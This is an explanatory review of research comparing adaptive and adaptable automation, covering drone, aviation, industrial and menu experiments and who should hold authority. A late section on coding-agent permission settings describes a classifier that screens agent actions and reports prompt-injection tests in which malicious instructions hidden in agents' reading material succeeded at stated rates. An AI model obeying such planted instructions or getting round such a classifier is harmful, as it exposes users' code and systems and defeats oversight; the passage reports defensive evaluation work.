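It is doubtful that the ten-second key was a fair test of adaptable automation. Most participants with the key used automation for only about 7% of their 45 minutes of work, or roughly 19 presses. Someone who wanted a minute of automation while sorting out the fuel tanks had to press the key six times. The researchers chose 10 seconds because automation lasted that long on average in the EEG experiment, but there the computer started it each time, with no effort from the participant.

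If automation saves 20 seconds of work per minute, as in the earlier drone examples, using it for ten seconds saves only about 3 seconds, which may not be worth the effort of deciding to turn it on. The drone operator's button for handing over the routes and most plays in a delegation interface avoid this problem because one decision can provide many minutes of help.

Bailey and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using longer spells or letting operators set the length. Either change would reduce the number of decisions, but operators would still have to judge whether they needed help. The experiment is good evidence that this judgement takes effort, but it is a poor guide to how much effort a well-designed adaptable system would require.

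### More training, and a slower task

Participants in the EEG and space-bar experiments had practised for 20 minutes. In 2012, Sauer, Kao and Wastell gave 36 people three hours of training on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then tested them in a four-hour session, partly in noise and partly in quiet. The automation changed when particular events occurred for one group, and according to the participant's performance for another. The third group controlled the automation themselves.

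No group performed clearly better than the others. People with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than both other groups, even though the system also held authority in the other adaptive group.

Johnson suggests that this is because operators may worry about the automation taking over whenever their performance drops. An event trigger is less personal than a performance trigger, which can feel like a reprimand. For example, if the drone software takes over the routes because three drones have reported sightings, the operator has no reason to feel criticised.

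Sauer and colleagues noted that adaptable automation may also be easier to design because it needs no trigger. This is a practical advantage when performance is equal. A team designing the drone software could spend the money on a better planner instead of on sensors and a model of the operator.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical articles, only six of which dealt with adaptable automation. They report that a 2013 experiment by Sauer and colleagues found better overall performance when the system did the switching, but lower workload, better awareness and more trust when people did it. Park and colleagues (2018) found that the adaptive system did better on both performance and workload. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that neither kind could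 maximise performance while maintaining awareness.

Part of the disagreement about workload may come from how researchers measured it. Saghafian and colleagues point out that the 2013 result relies on what participants said about their workload, while Park and colleagues also took objective measurements. People may find the same amount of work easier when they have chosen it. The tasks also differed, so measurement is only one possible explanation.

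Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared adaptive and adaptable automation in a study where people supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles. Participants reported a higher workload when they set the level of automation themselves than when the system set it based on their performance, but they also noticed more changes and felt more confident in their decisions. As with the space bar, control took effort, but here it also seems to have helped the participants.

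### A prompt instead of a button

At authority level 5, the software makes a suggestion and the operator decides, so the operator doesn't have to work out when help is needed. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared this arrangement with automatic switching in an experiment for the US Army.

Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, tracked a target, put out warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel in four ten-minute blocks. A computer model estimated the workload of the current mix of tasks. It could also project workload five seconds ahead because it had access to the simulation's script. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software picked the task that would help most if automated or returned to the pilot. In the "forced" condition, the software made the change itself. In the "voluntary" condition,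 a switch on the screen changed colour, and the pilot decided what to do.

The pilots rated their workload almost the same in every condition, between 60 and 62 out of 100. Having control didn't increase their workload the way it had for the students with the space bar, probably in part because the software did the monitoring and the pilots only had to respond. On the radio task, the pilots averaged 69 with voluntary switching and 44 with forced switching.

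The results for awareness were more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. Vogl and colleagues paused the simulation at intervals to ask the pilots questions, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. On questions about comprehension, pilots averaged 0.84 with voluntary switching and 0.64 with forced switching. On questions about immediate facts, such as which warning lights were on, they scored 0.56 with voluntary switching and 0.64 with forced switching. Answering prompts may have taken some attention away from the displays.

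One comprehension question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Pilots who had approved each change would find this easier to answer, so some of the benefit may come from remembering their own decisions. That memory is still useful, since a pilot who remembers handing the radio over to the automation is less likely to assume they are still operating it.

The pilots rated their trust in the automation about the same in all conditions. Vogl and colleagues still conclude, mainly from eye-tracking data, that voluntary switching improved trust. When the fuel task was automated, pilots spent about 13% of their viewing time on it with voluntary switching and 26% with forced switching. Looking less at an automated task can be a sign of trust, but the software scored only about 80% of the maximum on its tasks, so some of the checking may have been worthwhile.

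The experiment also varied transparency by showing a panel with the estimated workload and the switching thresholds in two of the four blocks. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and harmed multitasking, and they recommend leaving it off by default and showing it on demand. But their table of averages seems to contradict this. They reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher values would mean more workload, and the reversed scores are lower with the panel. Undoing the reversal gives a multitasking efficiency of about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it.

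In the same table, pilots also predicted what would happen next much better with the panel (0.63 against 0.29), although their comprehension was somewhat worse. Unless the table is wrong, the case for hiding the panel is weak. The panel also let pilots adjust how the software made its decisions, so any effect could come from the extra control as well as the extra information. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison of voluntary with forced switching.

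### A trigger that measures the right thing

Adaptive automation is at a disadvantage when it responds to workload, because every workload trigger relies on a proxy. It doesn't have this disadvantage when it responds to something a sensor can measure directly, such as distance. Berretta and colleagues had 27 people assemble gearboxes with an industrial robot. In the adaptive condition, the robot's speed depended on how close the person was. In the adaptable condition, the person set the speed with buttons, and in a third condition the speed stayed constant.

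The adaptive group had the fastest production times in all four rounds. They also reported a better fit with the workplace and more "flow", or absorption in an activity. The adaptable group reported more autonomy but also higher task demands. Trust in the robot rose with experience, and the groups became more alike.

These results are suggestive at best, since the experiment had 27 people spread over three conditions, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. Some of the time saved may also have come directly from the robot. If it speeds up whenever the worker steps back, production time will fall even if the worker does nothing differently. But the pattern makes sense for this task. A worker using both hands to work on a gearbox has little reason to want to adjust a robot's speed, and no special knowledge that would help them do it better than a sensor.

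The drone operator, by contrast, may know that a quiet period is about to end or that a particular gully needs a person to inspect it. The software could not learn either of these things from a distance sensor.

### Do operators know when they need help?

In her 2022 review, "Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation", Calhoun argues for giving operators authority. She wants researchers to spend less effort on improving adaptive systems and more on testing adaptable automation with efficient interfaces. Berretta and colleagues trace her position to concerns about transparency, trust and accountability as systems become more autonomous.

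Calhoun also co-wrote the paper on the 2012 experiment with Kidwell. The group thought then that a system that rebalanced workload automatically might be more effective, because controlling the automation added to the operator's workload. An efficient interface is one answer to this objection. The space-bar experiment did not test that answer, because pressing a key every ten seconds is a very inefficient form of control.

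A harder problem for adaptable automation is that operators may misjudge their own state. Saghafian and colleagues warn that operators may not notice they need help until it is too late, or may be too busy to work out which level of automation would suit. Operators who don't notice they need help will leave the automation off when it would help them, even if the control for turning it on is well designed.

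An experiment on choosing levels of automation suggests a related gap between what people prefer and how well they perform. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, screened 303 students for attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention, and selected 18 with low scores and 18 with high ones. The participants had to pick out brief lines and tones from slightly longer ones, helped by software that was right 90% of the time. They could switch at any time among four levels of automation, from doing everything themselves to letting the software answer and vetoing its mistakes.

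People with poorer attentional control preferred more automation, which seems sensible. But participants performed better in a second experiment, where the researchers assigned them a level, than when they could choose. Thropp and colleagues conclude that the amount of control operators want may differ from the amount they need. In their task, a participant who picked the highest of the four levels and never used the veto would still have been right 90% of the time, so doing more by hand only made sense for someone who could be right more often than that.

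This finding is evidence against free choice, but not for adaptive automation, because the alternative was a level that stayed fixed throughout the task. Choosing may also have distracted participants, so they could have done worse even if they knew what they needed.

The space-bar experiment is similarly hard to interpret. Participants who used the key more often had larger tracking errors, and the number of switches accounted for 69% of the variation in those errors. Bailey and colleagues think the switching distracted people from tracking. It is just as possible that people who tracked badly noticed and asked for more help, which would mean they judged their own state quite well.

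Saghafian and colleagues also report that operators tend to change the level of automation as little as possible, so they never learn what the other levels can do. An operator who always plans routes by hand won't find out how good the software is at planning them.

None of this shows that a system would judge better. A trigger can misclassify effort as overload or activate only after performance has dropped, so a person's misjudgements should be compared with the errors of a real trigger, not a perfect one. Operators and triggers also tend to make different errors. Operators may not notice that their performance is slipping, while the software may not detect that they are about to become busy. Sauer and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an adaptable system could prompt operators when their performance or physiological signals indicate a need for help. The voluntary condition in the Army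 experiment was similar, but its prompts came from a model of the tasks rather than measurements of the pilot.

Calhoun's concern about accountability also applies despite these doubts, because an operator who judges their own workload poorly may still be held accountable for the result.

### What the meta-analysis can't separate

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies found that automation whose level changes during use improved task performance by about a third of a standard deviation compared with static automation or manual control (Hedges' g of about 0.35, 95% CI 0.10 to 0.60). Trust and safety measures, such as situation awareness and recovery from failures, improved by a similar amount. These comparisons don't settle whether adaptive or adaptable automation performs better.

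Johnson sorted the studies by authority into adaptive, adaptable and mixed-initiative groups, and planned to compare the groups where there were enough studies. But the paper gives no separate estimate for any group. It also doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't do the sorting themselves.

The conclusions about authority therefore rest on Johnson's reading of individual studies. Johnson favours systems that switch by themselves but let the operator override them quickly, and reports that triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest benefits and those based on performance the smallest. Johnson gives no figures for this ranking either. The studies discussed under performance include the 2012 experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell, which had neither a static nor a manual condition, so it can't be used to compare either kind of switching with a fixed level.

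### Why the results differ

The pace of the task probably explains much of this. In the tracking task, the need for help could come and go within seconds, so an operator who takes even two or three seconds to decide loses much of the benefit. An operator running a slow industrial process can set a level of automation and leave it alone for many minutes. The drone operator could face both situations in one search, since a rush of sightings may last twenty minutes, while a drone drifting toward a power line needs a response at once.

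Adaptable automation also depends on operators understanding their options, and 20 minutes of practice may not be enough for that. Sauer's participants had three hours of training, which may be one reason they could take control without reporting more workload than the event-triggered group. But experience could also make people confident enough to refuse help they need.

The results for adaptive automation depend on how good the trigger's information is. A proximity sensor measures exactly how far away a worker is, and the Army's model could use events up to five seconds ahead in a script. Real flights have no script, so a trigger built for a real cockpit would probably make more mistakes, and forced switching might then perform worse than it did in the simulation.

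These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. None of these studies varied the pace or the training while comparing the same two systems, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. The table lists what each experiment compared and found.

| Comparison | Task and people | What the operator controlled | Task performance | Workload, awareness and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
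| Bailey and colleagues | Simulated flight tasks; two experiments with 36 students each | A key that automated tracking for 10 seconds | No significant difference between the systems | Higher workload with the key; awareness better with the EEG system only in the published abstract |
| Sauer, Kao and Wastell | Process control in noise and quiet; 36 people | The automation, throughout the session | No clear winner | More self-confidence with operator control; highest workload with the performance trigger |
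| Kidwell and colleagues | Supervising several simulated vehicles | The level of automation | More changes noticed with operator control | Higher workload and more confidence with operator control |
| Thropp and colleagues | Detecting lines and tones; 36 students in the free-choice experiment | A choice of four levels, compared with assigned levels | Better with assigned levels | People with low attentional control preferred more automation |
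| Berretta and colleagues | Gearbox assembly with a robot; 27 people | Buttons for the robot's speed | Fastest when the robot adjusted its own speed | More autonomy but higher demands with the buttons; trust became similar over time |
| Vogl and colleagues | Simulated flight tasks; 24 Army aviators | Whether to accept the software's suggestions | Better on the radio task with voluntary switching | Same rated workload and trust; better comprehension but worse perception with voluntary switching |

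## When should the system act without asking, and can authority be shared?

The case for letting a system act without asking is strongest when a decision must be made faster than a person can make it. Suppose one of the search drones is 24 metres from a power line and drifting toward it at 8 metres a second, so it will hit the line in three seconds. An operator studying another drone's pictures might take two seconds to notice an alarm, two to work out which drone it concerns and one to press a control. That is already two seconds too late, and a request for permission to steer away would add to the delay.

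Rouse argued for adaptive aiding on the grounds that an overloaded person has no attention to spare for arranging help. With a three-second deadline, even a rested and attentive operator may be unable to respond in time. The software can calculate the time left from distance and speed, so it doesn't need a proxy for the operator's workload.

Inagaki cites two experiments by Harris and colleagues that extend the case to less extreme situations. In 1994 they found that when workload might change abruptly or unexpectedly, letting people turn on the automation could help less than letting the computer do it. In 1993 they found that tired participants were less likely to turn it on when they were supposed to. A prompt might be enough in such cases, if the operator has time to answer it.

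### An engine fails during takeoff

Inagaki worked out who should hold authority when a warning of engine failure comes as an airliner accelerates down the runway. The standard rule depends on V1, a speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the warning comes below V1. At V1 or above, too little runway remains to stop safely, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

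The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the warning, judge the situation, decide and begin to slow down. In a paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Inagaki reports that pilots abandon about one takeoff in 3,000, and that about one in 1,000 of these ends with the aircraft overrunning the runway, or about one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58% of the overruns, the pilot decided to stop when the aircraft was already above V1.

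Inagaki's model compares the expected loss after a warning if the software decides with the loss if the pilot does. It allows for false warnings, for the pilot's delay and for the chance that the pilot misjudges the warning. It also allows for a pilot who can't tell whether the warning is true. A "trusting" pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, while a "doubting" pilot assumes that it is working and tends to keep going. The order of the expected losses, from smallest to largest, depends on the speed:

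- Far below V1, the order is doubting pilot, trusting pilot, software (the last two may be equal). The pilot should have authority.
- Closer to V1, the doubting pilot still does better than the trusting one, but the software may do better or worse than either. This remains true when the pilot is too slow to start stopping by V1 but the software is not.
- So close to V1 that neither can start stopping in time, the order is software, doubting pilot, trusting pilot. The software should have authority.

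A simplified example shows why the answer changes. Give a stop at low speed a cost of 1, a stop just before V1 a cost of 4, a takeoff with a failed engine a cost of 10, and a stop that begins too late a cost of 100. A takeoff with healthy engines costs nothing. The software stops at every warning if it can do so in time, and otherwise keeps going. Far below V1, the pilot has time to tell true warnings from false ones. Near V1, the pilot is too slow to stop in time and keeps going after 99 warnings in 100, but makes a late stop after the other one. (All the numbers are invented.)

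| When the warning comes | Expected loss if 90% of warnings are true | Expected loss if 20% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Software 1.0, pilot 0.9 | Software 1.0, pilot 0.2 |
| Near V1, when only the software can stop in time | Software 4.0, pilot 9.9 | Software 4.0, pilot 3.0 |
| Almost at V1, when neither can | Software 9.0, pilot 9.9 | Software 2.0, pilot 3.0 |

When only the software can stop in time, it does better than the pilot if warnings are reliable but worse if they are unreliable, because it would keep abandoning safe takeoffs at high speed. When neither can stop in time, the software does better however reliable the warnings are, because it never tries to stop when it is too late.

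In that last situation, the software uses its authority only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki observes that no pilot would accept software that abandoned a takeoff while the pilot was trying to continue. But a moment earlier, the software's only advantage is that it can still stop the takeoff, so a similar conflict could arise then.

Inagaki proved these results mathematically, but they depend on the model's assumptions. To find the speeds at which authority should change, a designer would need realistic figures for pilots' delays, false warnings and how bad each outcome would be.

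A better display can reduce the need for software authority. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret the message. In Inagaki's model, an explicit "go" message makes the pilot as good as the software when it is too late for either to stop. In an experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999, *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*) found that "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than conventional messages. But according to Inagaki, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the software.

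### Leaks in a heating plant

Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh also tested this kind of authority with people running a simulated heating plant. Their 2000 article *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* was part of this research. Inagaki describes one experiment in his paper for Scerbo and Mouloua.

Thirty computer science students controlled the temperature of an apartment complex by hand while also dealing with faults in the pipes. A leak lost some of the water flowing through a pipe, while a break lost all of it. In the manual mode, the computer gave warnings and suggestions but acted only on command. In the adaptive mode, it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. Every student used both modes, and half started with each. The computer's warnings were correct 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the student's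 group.

Participants had more accidents in the manual mode (p = 0.0023), such as letting a heated reservoir run dry or flooding the floor. The paper gives no accident counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Software authority did not improve every outcome. Unnecessary shutdowns became more likely as the warnings became less reliable, and the effect of reliability differed between the two modes. Inagaki concludes that people should stay in control when the aim is to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. People also managed small faults more efficiently, especially when the warnings were reliable. In severe faults, the adaptive mode limited water loss better, however reliable the warnings were. As in the takeoff model, the computer's advantage was greatest when delay did the most harm.

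Operators may still dislike being overruled. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed how people rated their trust in automation that took safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust did not decline when the automation was always right, but it tended to fall when it was highly reliable but imperfect. More generally, trust fell when people disagreed with automation that was correct. Because real systems are never perfect, designers should expect some loss of trust even when the system acts correctly.

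### Narrow authority, agreed in advance

Pilots can accept a system that takes control from them, as automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft shows. If the pilot doesn't respond to a warning, the system steers the aircraft away from the ground. The US Air Force began installing such a system in its F-16s in 2014. Two years later, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive before it hit the ground.

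The system has authority over one manoeuvre in one kind of emergency, and pilots know this before they take off. It can also wait until a pilot who was going to react would already have done so, which reduces unwanted interventions. After the recovery, the pilot can fly the aircraft again.

This suggests that short deadlines justify giving the system authority over actions that can't wait, but not over every change in the level of automation. The drone operator could agree before the flight that the software will steer drones away from power lines, and still decide who plans the routes. A five-second delay in handing over route planning will rarely matter much.

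Inagaki suggests another narrow use of authority, based on the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots applied maximum thrust to climb away from a mountain but forgot to retract the speed brakes, the panels on the wings that create drag. He argues that the aircraft could have avoided the crash by retracting them automatically, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time.

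Airliners also give automation narrow authority over information. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches a set height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time, such as 25 seconds after V1. Pilots can learn this rule in advance, so they can know that silence during this period doesn't mean nothing is wrong.

Narrow authority can still cause harm if the computer acts on a false reading. Inagaki notes that giving a computer authority may add to operators' work, because they may have to watch it carefully in case it fails. Having many narrow rules is also a problem, because an operator could easily remember one rule about power lines but not thirty that sometimes conflict.

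### Three ways to share authority

**The system proposes and the operator decides.** This is the most predictable arrangement, because the drone software never takes over the routes without the operator's agreement. Answering the prompts may not add much work. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators rated their workload about the same whether they answered prompts or the software switched by itself.

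The design fails if the operator is too busy to answer or approves everything without reading it. Short, clear proposals reduce the first problem. For instance, the collision-avoidance system on airliners may tell pilots to "climb, climb, climb", and they are supposed to begin within five seconds. They can disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong.

**The operator sets limits within which the system adapts.** The drone operator might allow the software to take over the routes across open ground whenever three drones report sightings, but never the route over the gully. The operator can't be sure when the software will take over but knows which routes it can't control. Most of the work of setting these limits happens before the mission, when there is time.

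The limits may be wrong once the mission changes, and a busy operator may forget them. Operators may also set very broad limits because writing precise ones is tedious. The system's behavior is then little more predictable to them, although they have formally agreed to everything it does.

**The operator decides unless time runs out.** The drone software might announce that it will take over the routes in ten seconds unless the operator cancels. An operator who agrees has almost nothing to do, but one who disagrees has to notice the message and respond before the deadline. Hussein and Abbass describe a broader version, in which the system makes changes under hard time constraints and the operator makes them otherwise.

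This design fails when the operator hasn't seen the message and the system treats the silence as agreement. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that a veto assumes the person is monitoring the computer and has a way to stop it. A countdown is therefore least predictable for a distracted operator, who may discover the change only after it has happened.

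Inagaki proposes a "level 6.5" for very urgent actions, in which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, and the operator cannot veto it. This gives the operator some warning without implying that there is time to object.

The person and the system may also act at the same time. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya in Japan unintentionally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot then pushed the controls to descend, the autopilot countered with a stronger command to climb, and the aircraft crashed. Any system that can take control needs a clear rule for when it must yield control to the operator, and the operator has to know how to make it do so.

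A computer simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) compared consent, veto and automatic action in a nuclear plant emergency whose procedure included shutting off the flow in a pipe. Inagaki reports that the veto design had the shortest expected completion time, while acting first and informing the operator afterwards gave the best results for workload. The fastest arrangement therefore need not be the least demanding, although the results depend on the simulated reliability of the people and the automation.

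### Permission settings in AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, now let many people set limits within which a system adapts. The user chooses a permission setting, and under some settings the agent decides which actions need approval.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach but takes work to maintain. They could also turn off the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

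In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, instead of the user, checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions manually again.

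Users can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an organisation's administrators can turn it off for everyone. But users don't set all the limits in auto mode. For example, Claude Code ignores a user's rule allowing the agent to run any code while in this mode. The classifier is also meant never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

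Anthropic's data suggest that asking for consent to every action works poorly. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This could partly be because most commands were harmless, so the company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

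The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The comparison also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks something the user wants. It is strong evidence against relying on repeated prompts to catch rare dangers, but it doesn't show that users make poor decisions about larger questions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may think more about a plan than about a single command, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

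How much a permission setting protects the user depends partly on the agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time with permission checks off and never with auto mode on, so auto mode could lower the rate only slightly.

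Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used Claude Code before auto mode became the default. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

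These users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for moments when they needed to intervene. According to the summary, automatic approval rose because people changed the default settings as they came to trust the agent. But people who find an agent useful are also more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who kept using it.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users receive a notice and can choose another setting, but accepting a default is weaker consent than a fighter pilot gives after training with a collision-avoidance system. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers and businesses rely on. To follow this advice, users have to recognise such a change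 before the agent makes it.

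## What have self-adjusting menus and software shown about user control?

Office software rearranged its own menus long before coding agents existed, and researchers have measured how this affects users. A self-adjusting menu changes what is on the screen while the user still does the task. The drone software would do something similar if it hid the reasons for its routes when it inferred overload, so experiments on menus are relevant to transparency as well as automation. Menu selections are quick and easy to repeat, so an experimenter can time hundreds in an hour and detect very small differences. But a hidden reason might lead the searchers to miss the hiker, while a missing menu item delays the user for only a moment.

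### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated at two conferences on user interfaces. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects and see the result at once, as when they drag a file into a folder. He wanted interfaces to be "comprehensible, predictable and controllable", a phrase from the title of his paper that year. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn users' habits and act for them, which she had written about in a 1994 article, "Agents that reduce work and information overload". She argued in the debate that people would want to hand over some tasks even if the interface for doing them were perfect, just as most drivers would rather not repair their own engines.

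Shneiderman's and Maes's positions partly overlapped, since Maes saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation and accepted that users had to understand and control them. They disagreed in practice over where designers should put their effort. Shneiderman's side wanted simple, predictable tools that users could adjust themselves, while Maes's side thought a good enough algorithm would free users to concentrate on their work instead of managing their tools.

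### Three versions of one menu

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, ran what they describe as the first experiment to compare the efficiency of the adaptive and adaptable approaches. They used split menus, which Shneiderman had developed with Andrew Sears. A split menu puts the items people use most in a short section at the top and the rest below.

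In all three versions, the top section had room for four items. The static menu held the four that the researchers knew the task would require most often. The adaptive menu started with the same four but could change after every selection, with two places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. The adaptable menu started with an empty top section, which participants could fill by clicking arrows beside the items.

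Twenty-seven students used all three versions, in different orders. The task was a sequence of 200 selections from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, with the commands renamed as cities, drinks and occupations so that knowing Word would not help. Participants went through the sequence once for practice and again for measurement, and could customise the adaptable menu only in the break between them.

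| Menu | Mean time, all 27 people | Mean time, the 22 who customised it to suit the task | People who liked it best | People who found it most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 | 15 |

People were significantly faster with the static menu than with the adaptive one, regardless of the order in which they used the menus. Their speed with the adaptable menu depended on whether they used it first. Those who had already used another version were 27 to 29 seconds faster with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one, and about as fast as with the static one. Those who used the adaptable menu first took 42 seconds longer than with the static menu.

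This happened because four of the five people who customised badly or not at all had used the adaptable menu first. Apart from a practice session of 20 selections, they had not yet used a menu with the common items at the top, so they may not have realised why it was worth making one. The arrows were simple, but that was not enough to get everyone to use them.

The comparison disadvantaged the adaptive menu in one respect, because that menu started with the ideal four items. It could beat the static menu only by adapting to short-term patterns, and every change risked replacing a useful item. Designers of real software would not know the ideal four items beforehand.

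The comparison also favoured the adaptable menu because the times exclude the average of 142 seconds that participants spent customising it. The 22 people who customised successfully saved 26 seconds per 200 selections with the adaptable menu compared with the adaptive one. At that rate, they would need nearly 1,100 selections to recover the time, or about five months of the office assistant's work in those three menus. Compared with an ordinary, uncustomised menu, they would recover it in fewer than 400.

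Sixteen people thought they had been most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was never significantly faster than the static one. Control seems to have made the work feel faster. Fifteen people preferred the adaptable menu and 8 preferred the adaptive one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Findlater and McGrenere note that those who liked the adaptive menu liked it strongly, and they suggest combining the two.

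### Moving an item or copying it

An earlier study by McGrenere, Ronald Baecker and Kellogg Booth had seemed to support user control more strongly. In 2002 they let people build a personal version of Microsoft Word that contained only the functions they wanted, and compared it over a long period with the standard version, whose adaptive menus hid items that a person rarely used. About 65% of participants preferred the version they had built, and 15% preferred the adaptive one.

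Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, point out that the personal version was much simpler than the standard one and also had the adaptive menus turned off. People may have liked it because it had fewer buttons, because the buttons stayed where they were, or both. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed a simple version that adapted or a full version that didn't.

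Gajos and colleagues suspected that how a system adapts also matters. They built three adaptive versions of Word's toolbars. The "split" version copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. The "moving" version took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, which pushed the other buttons aside. The third highlighted useful buttons in magenta.

In the first experiment, 26 people edited documents with each version and with ordinary Word. They rated the split version significantly higher than ordinary Word, but did not rate the moving version significantly higher. In the second, eight people clicked on buttons as the computer named them. They were significantly faster with the split version than without adaptation (p = 0.003), while the moving version's advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.073). In theory, the moving version should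 have done better, because every button it promoted had been hard to reach.

These results support copying over moving, but less strongly than later accounts suggest. The split and moving versions did not differ significantly in speed or satisfaction ratings. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) nevertheless cites the 2006 experiments as showing that copying is faster than moving and that users prefer it.

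They also distinguish elective adaptation, which the user can ignore, from mandatory adaptation, which the user can't. Copying a button is elective because the old route still works. The menu changes in the 2004 experiment were mandatory because an item that moved to the top was no longer in its usual place. The system decides what to change in both cases, so elective adaptation is still adaptive, but it leaves users free to carry on as before.

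Elective adaptation also has a drawback, because users have to check an extra place for anything useful. In the 2006 experiment, participants ignored between 7% and 19% of the helpful copies. For the drone display, an elective design would copy the most important reason for a route to a prominent place and leave the full list where the operator expects it. A mandatory design would remove the reasons that the software classified as unimportant.

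How often the system adapts may matter too. The split menus that Sears and Shneiderman tested in 1994 changed at most once per session, and they worked well. Gajos and colleagues suspect that the 2004 menus did worse because they could change after every click, which made them harder to predict.

### Is it better to be right or predictable?

Shneiderman's side emphasised predictability, while Maes's side hoped for an algorithm that was usually right. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested predictability and accuracy separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. Twenty-three people found and clicked a series of buttons, either in their usual places or on an adaptive toolbar that held copies of eight of them.

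In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight buttons the participant had used most recently, a rule that most participants worked out. In the unpredictable conditions, its contents changed at random, except that the researchers controlled how often it contained the right button. They tested each kind of toolbar at 50% and 70% accuracy. Participants rated their experience on a seven-point scale.

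| Toolbar | Time for 50 buttons, after 10 to warm up | Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | Feeling in control | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 69% | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 89% | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 73% | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 84% | 5.05 | 2.73 |

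Accuracy and predictability both raised satisfaction overall and made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made them significantly faster and more likely to use the toolbar. A designer interested in speed should therefore choose a random toolbar with 70% accuracy over a predictable one with 50%. Participants also found the random toolbar more useful and less frustrating, though still less predictable. Gajos and colleagues conclude that a gain in one quality can't fully make up for a loss in the other.

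Predictability is useful partly because it helps users avoid looking in the wrong place. The researchers tracked some participants' eyes in an extra session. People looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the button there 41% of the time when the toolbar was random, and 34% of the time when it was predictable. The sample was small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if people could partly tell when the toolbar would help.

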